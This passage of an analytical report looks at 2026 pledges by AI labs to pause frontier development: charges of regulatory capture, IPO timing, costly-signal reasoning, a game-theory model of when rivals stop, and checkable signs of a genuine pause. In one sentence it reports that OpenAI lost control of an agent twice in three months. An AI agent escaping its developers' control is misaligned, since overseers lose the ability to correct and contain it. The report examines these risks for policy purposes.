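David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks the danger is exaggerated. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "this is becoming a panic". Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI has the opposite complaint. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he said that the employees' July letter played down the danger by opening with the remark that a good future "is not guaranteed". He pointed out that experts' estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilisation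 range from 2 percent to over 90 percent. Mowshowitz shared some of Soares's regret but thought that many people would not have signed a blunter letter. If so, readers can't infer much from its mild language about how worried the signatories were.

### Regulation that protects the leaders

*Regulatory capture* is when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Olson reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could lock in their lead. The day after the September endorsements, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier, but to stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process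 that would replace product liability. He thought liability and market pressure already gave them enough reason to be careful.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase critics can use against him. He probably meant to reassure companies that were afraid to slow down, but Sacks and Gurley object to a leader keeping its advantage while everyone slows.

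On liability, Amodei has a stronger reply. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. He also wanted states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government. A company seeking protection would usually want the opposite. He wrote this two months after Sacks's accusation, so he may have been responding to it, but in 2025 he had already publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI laws.

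Liability alone is also a weak deterrent to the worst disasters. A company that causes more damage than it is worth can't pay for all of it, and in a large enough catastrophe nobody would be left to sue. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but isn't enough.

The New York legislator Alex Bores makes almost the opposite accusation, that technology companies often call for one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do another. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI defends itself by saying it is working on safeguards no government yet requires, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. A company could seek rules it can shape while fighting the ones it can't, so the bills it supports or opposes are more informative than whether it says it wants regulation.

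On the cartel charge, Sacks believes the companies need no exemption to slow down, though a direct agreement between them would be legally risky. An analyst who suspected collusion could check what happened to prices and whether the agreement covered anything besides dangerous work.

### The share sale

Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO) when Amodei published his September essay. Olson reported that many people expected it to be the largest IPO in history, raising $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Warnings of catastrophe might help such a sale because they also advertise the product's power.

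The timing is suspicious, but Anthropic's share sale doesn't fully explain the calls for a slowdown. Altman endorsed pacing the same day and called a stock market debut for OpenAI "ill-advised", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). Investors didn't welcome the idea of a slowdown, and global markets dipped on the Monday after the endorsements. By 10 November, Anthropic had set a price range that valued it at no more than $1.4 trillion, as *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO* (Marcus, 2026) notes. That is 30 percent below the September figure. The fall doesn't rule out a sales tactic, because the tactic may have failed, and Marcus lists other reasons for investors to stay away, including nearly $900 billion in future liabilities.

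Anthropic's conduct after it sells shares to the public will be better evidence of why it made the promise. A pause that lowers revenue will have more opponents once public shareholders own part of the company. If Anthropic lengthens its 14-day wait anyway, it will be harder to argue that the promise was meant for investors.

### Chips and breakthroughs

A company that ran short of chips might say it was pausing out of caution. OpenAI's decision in August to hold back its largest reinforcement learning run would have looked the same from outside whether the reason was caution or a shortage. But the serious breach OpenAI had just disclosed is a simpler explanation than a shortage, which would probably also have caused slower service or higher prices.

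Rivals may suspect that a developer has paused because of a breakthrough. Shortly before the September endorsements, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. If OpenAI had then stopped work without explanation, its competitors could reasonably have guessed that it had something worth copying. Just knowing that a result is possible helps a follower decide where to use its compute.

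It is hard to announce a pause safely. A developer has to describe a danger in some detail to convince others that it is real, but a system that can do serious harm is usually also very capable. The description might therefore persuade one rival to stop and another to hurry. The developer could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by publishing what the model did and keeping the training methods secret.

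### What a pledge costs

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so," and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. Neither gave anything up by saying so, because there was no prospect of every competitor pausing.

Economists call an action a *costly signal* if someone insincere would lose too much by taking it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is sincere. Sincere and insincere companies would both sign a pledge if they lost nothing by it, so a signature wouldn't change that estimate. Now suppose that 30 percent of sincere companies would stop alone, but only 5 percent of insincere ones. If the company stops alone, the chance that it is sincere rises to 30 ÷ (30 + 5), or 86 percent.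 If it keeps working, the chance falls only to 70 ÷ (70 + 95), or 42 percent, so the outsider learns very little from its refusal to stop alone.

The percentages are invented, but sincere companies have a good reason not to stop alone. If Anthropic had stopped in November 2026, OpenAI would have caught up within days, and Anthropic would have lost a lot for almost no delay in AI progress. Sacks's challenge to the companies to slow down if they mean what they say is therefore a poor test of their sincerity.

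Stopping alone doesn't prove good motives either. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, but it had just lost control of an agent for the second time in three months, and carrying on might have hurt it even more. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

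A conditional pledge to pause costs a company more as its conditions become more likely to be met. If a pause would cost the company $10 billion, the pledge costs $100 million on average when the chance that everyone joins is 1 percent, and $5 billion when it is 50 percent. An insincere company should therefore become less cooperative as verification improves, perhaps by adding conditions or lobbying against audits.

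### What a refusal means

A developer that stays out of a pause may distrust the verification, dispute the danger or expect to gain by continuing. In the earlier payoff table, a developer slows only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. A developer that distrusts the verification might put the chance of its rival slowing at 30 percent and refuse. If better inspections raise its estimate to 60 percent, it joins.

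Inspections don't help with the other two beliefs. A developer that sees little danger, or a very large prize, may be in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which it races even if it trusts its rival completely. Evidence of danger could persuade a developer that doubts it. One that simply expects to win would stop racing only if it faced penalties or received a share of the benefits from cooperating.

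Officials in the Trump administration have given different reasons for opposing a pause. Sacks doubts the danger itself, so a Chinese halt would not answer his objection. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. A verified Chinese halt should answer that objection, though Bessent would need to be very confident that China had stopped, because he treats slowing alone as ruinous.

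Executives who oppose a slowdown also have business interests, though these don't show that their arguments are wrong. Nvidia sells the chips that a pause might leave idle. Olson reports that Huang and Nadella both favour open-weight models, which let companies build their own systems cheaply. Olson also reports that controls on AI could lead to restrictions on the Chinese models some American businesses use.

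A refusal to pause doesn't prove that a developer expects to gain, either, since firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can race at an expected loss. *Racing to Ruin* suggests another reason for refusing. If existing AI poses a serious danger that stopping wouldn't remove, a firm has less future profit to protect and may see little point in avoiding a bit more risk.

How participants respond to an outsider's refusal to join the pause depends on which explanation they believe. If they think the outsider only distrusts the inspections, they can stay paused and offer better ones. If they think it wants to overtake them, they have reason to plan an early restart, and undecided developers have reason not to join. If a competent rival has seen the test results and still disputes the danger, some participants may start to doubt the results. The outsider should therefore explain its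 refusal, though it may not give the real reason.

### What rivals learn when a developer stops

*Racing to Ruin* also examines two firms that each fear the other is irrational and will never stop. Stopping is again permanent, and the other firm learns of it after a random delay. If one unit of time in the paper's numerical example is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 65 percent a year, and racing brings a 63 percent chance of disaster each year.

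In that example, each firm's future is worth 10 if both stop at once, 1.18 if both race forever and 0.74 if it stops but its rival never does. With an average delay of six months, stopping first is worth 6.27 if the rival is rational, because the rival will eventually notice and stop too. If *p* is the chance that the rival is rational, stopping first pays when

*6.27p + 0.74(1 − p) > 1.18*

which means *p* above 8 percent. The firms could instead agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to keep working until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Waiting is worth 8.08 against a rational rival, so stopping on the agreed day pays only if *p* is above 18 percent. The table repeats both calculations for other delays.

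| Average time before a rival notices a stop | Trust needed to stop on an agreed day | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 9% | 17% |
| One year | 12% | 11% |
| Six months | 18% | 8% |
| One month | 52% | 5% |

Faster news makes it easier to stop first, because a rational rival soon follows. It also makes an agreed date harder to keep, because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. If trust is below both figures in a given row, both firms race until disaster. If it is between them and an agreed date needs less trust than stopping first, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Once trust is high enough to make stopping first worthwhile, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. With a six-month delay and 20 percent trust, for example, the chance of that is at most 12 percent.

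Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in *Import AI 468* (2026) as "trust, but verify" and compared the problem to nuclear arms control. That summary is fair for the extremes, but with 10 percent trust, cutting the delay from two years to one would rule out an agreed stop that was possible before.

The required trust is low only because the example assumes such a high risk of disaster. If the yearly risk is 45 percent instead of 63, a firm needs 19 percent trust to stop first with a six-month delay, up from 8. If the yearly risk is below about 39 percent, a firm that sees its rival stop will not follow, because the profits from continuing outweigh the danger. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent over a decade is only about 1 percent a year. His figure is a lower bound, and the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, but a rival that thought the same way would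 probably welcome its competitor's pause and continue.

A rational firm in the model can be certain that a rival is rational only when it sees the rival stop, since irrational firms never do. Suppose two real developers agree to stop today, and each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other will. If news of a stop takes six months on average to arrive, a year without news should lower that estimate to 12 percent. A paused developer that can restart might well do so then, even if its rival had stopped on the first day. Regular confirmation from inspectors would prevent this mistake.

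### Signs of a real pause

Real rivals see announcements, which an insincere company can also make. Outsiders can look for several facts that are harder to fake:

- The developer names the work that has stopped and the date it stopped, and includes unreleased models.
- Records of chip use show the affected computers standing idle or doing other work.
- The developer misses a product date, loses sales or gives up a planned training run.
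- It set the conditions for restarting in advance, and someone else decides whether it has met them.
- Work stays stopped after a rival releases a better model or the developer completes a share sale.
- Its lobbyists support laws that would make the same promise binding.

Whoever checks these facts also has to be independent. Constantin reports that Sacks questioned METR's independence. Olson describes financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic that competitors might not accept, and notes that many safety organisations employ former lab staff or use the labs' models for free. Non-participants would find the findings more convincing if they came from several evaluators, including one that the non-participants chose.

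The September endorsements had none of these signs, though Amodei's offer to admit evaluators could help outsiders look for them. OpenAI's pause later that month had some of them. The company named much of the work that had stopped, accepted a delay and set a condition for restarting, but it judged for itself when it had met that condition.
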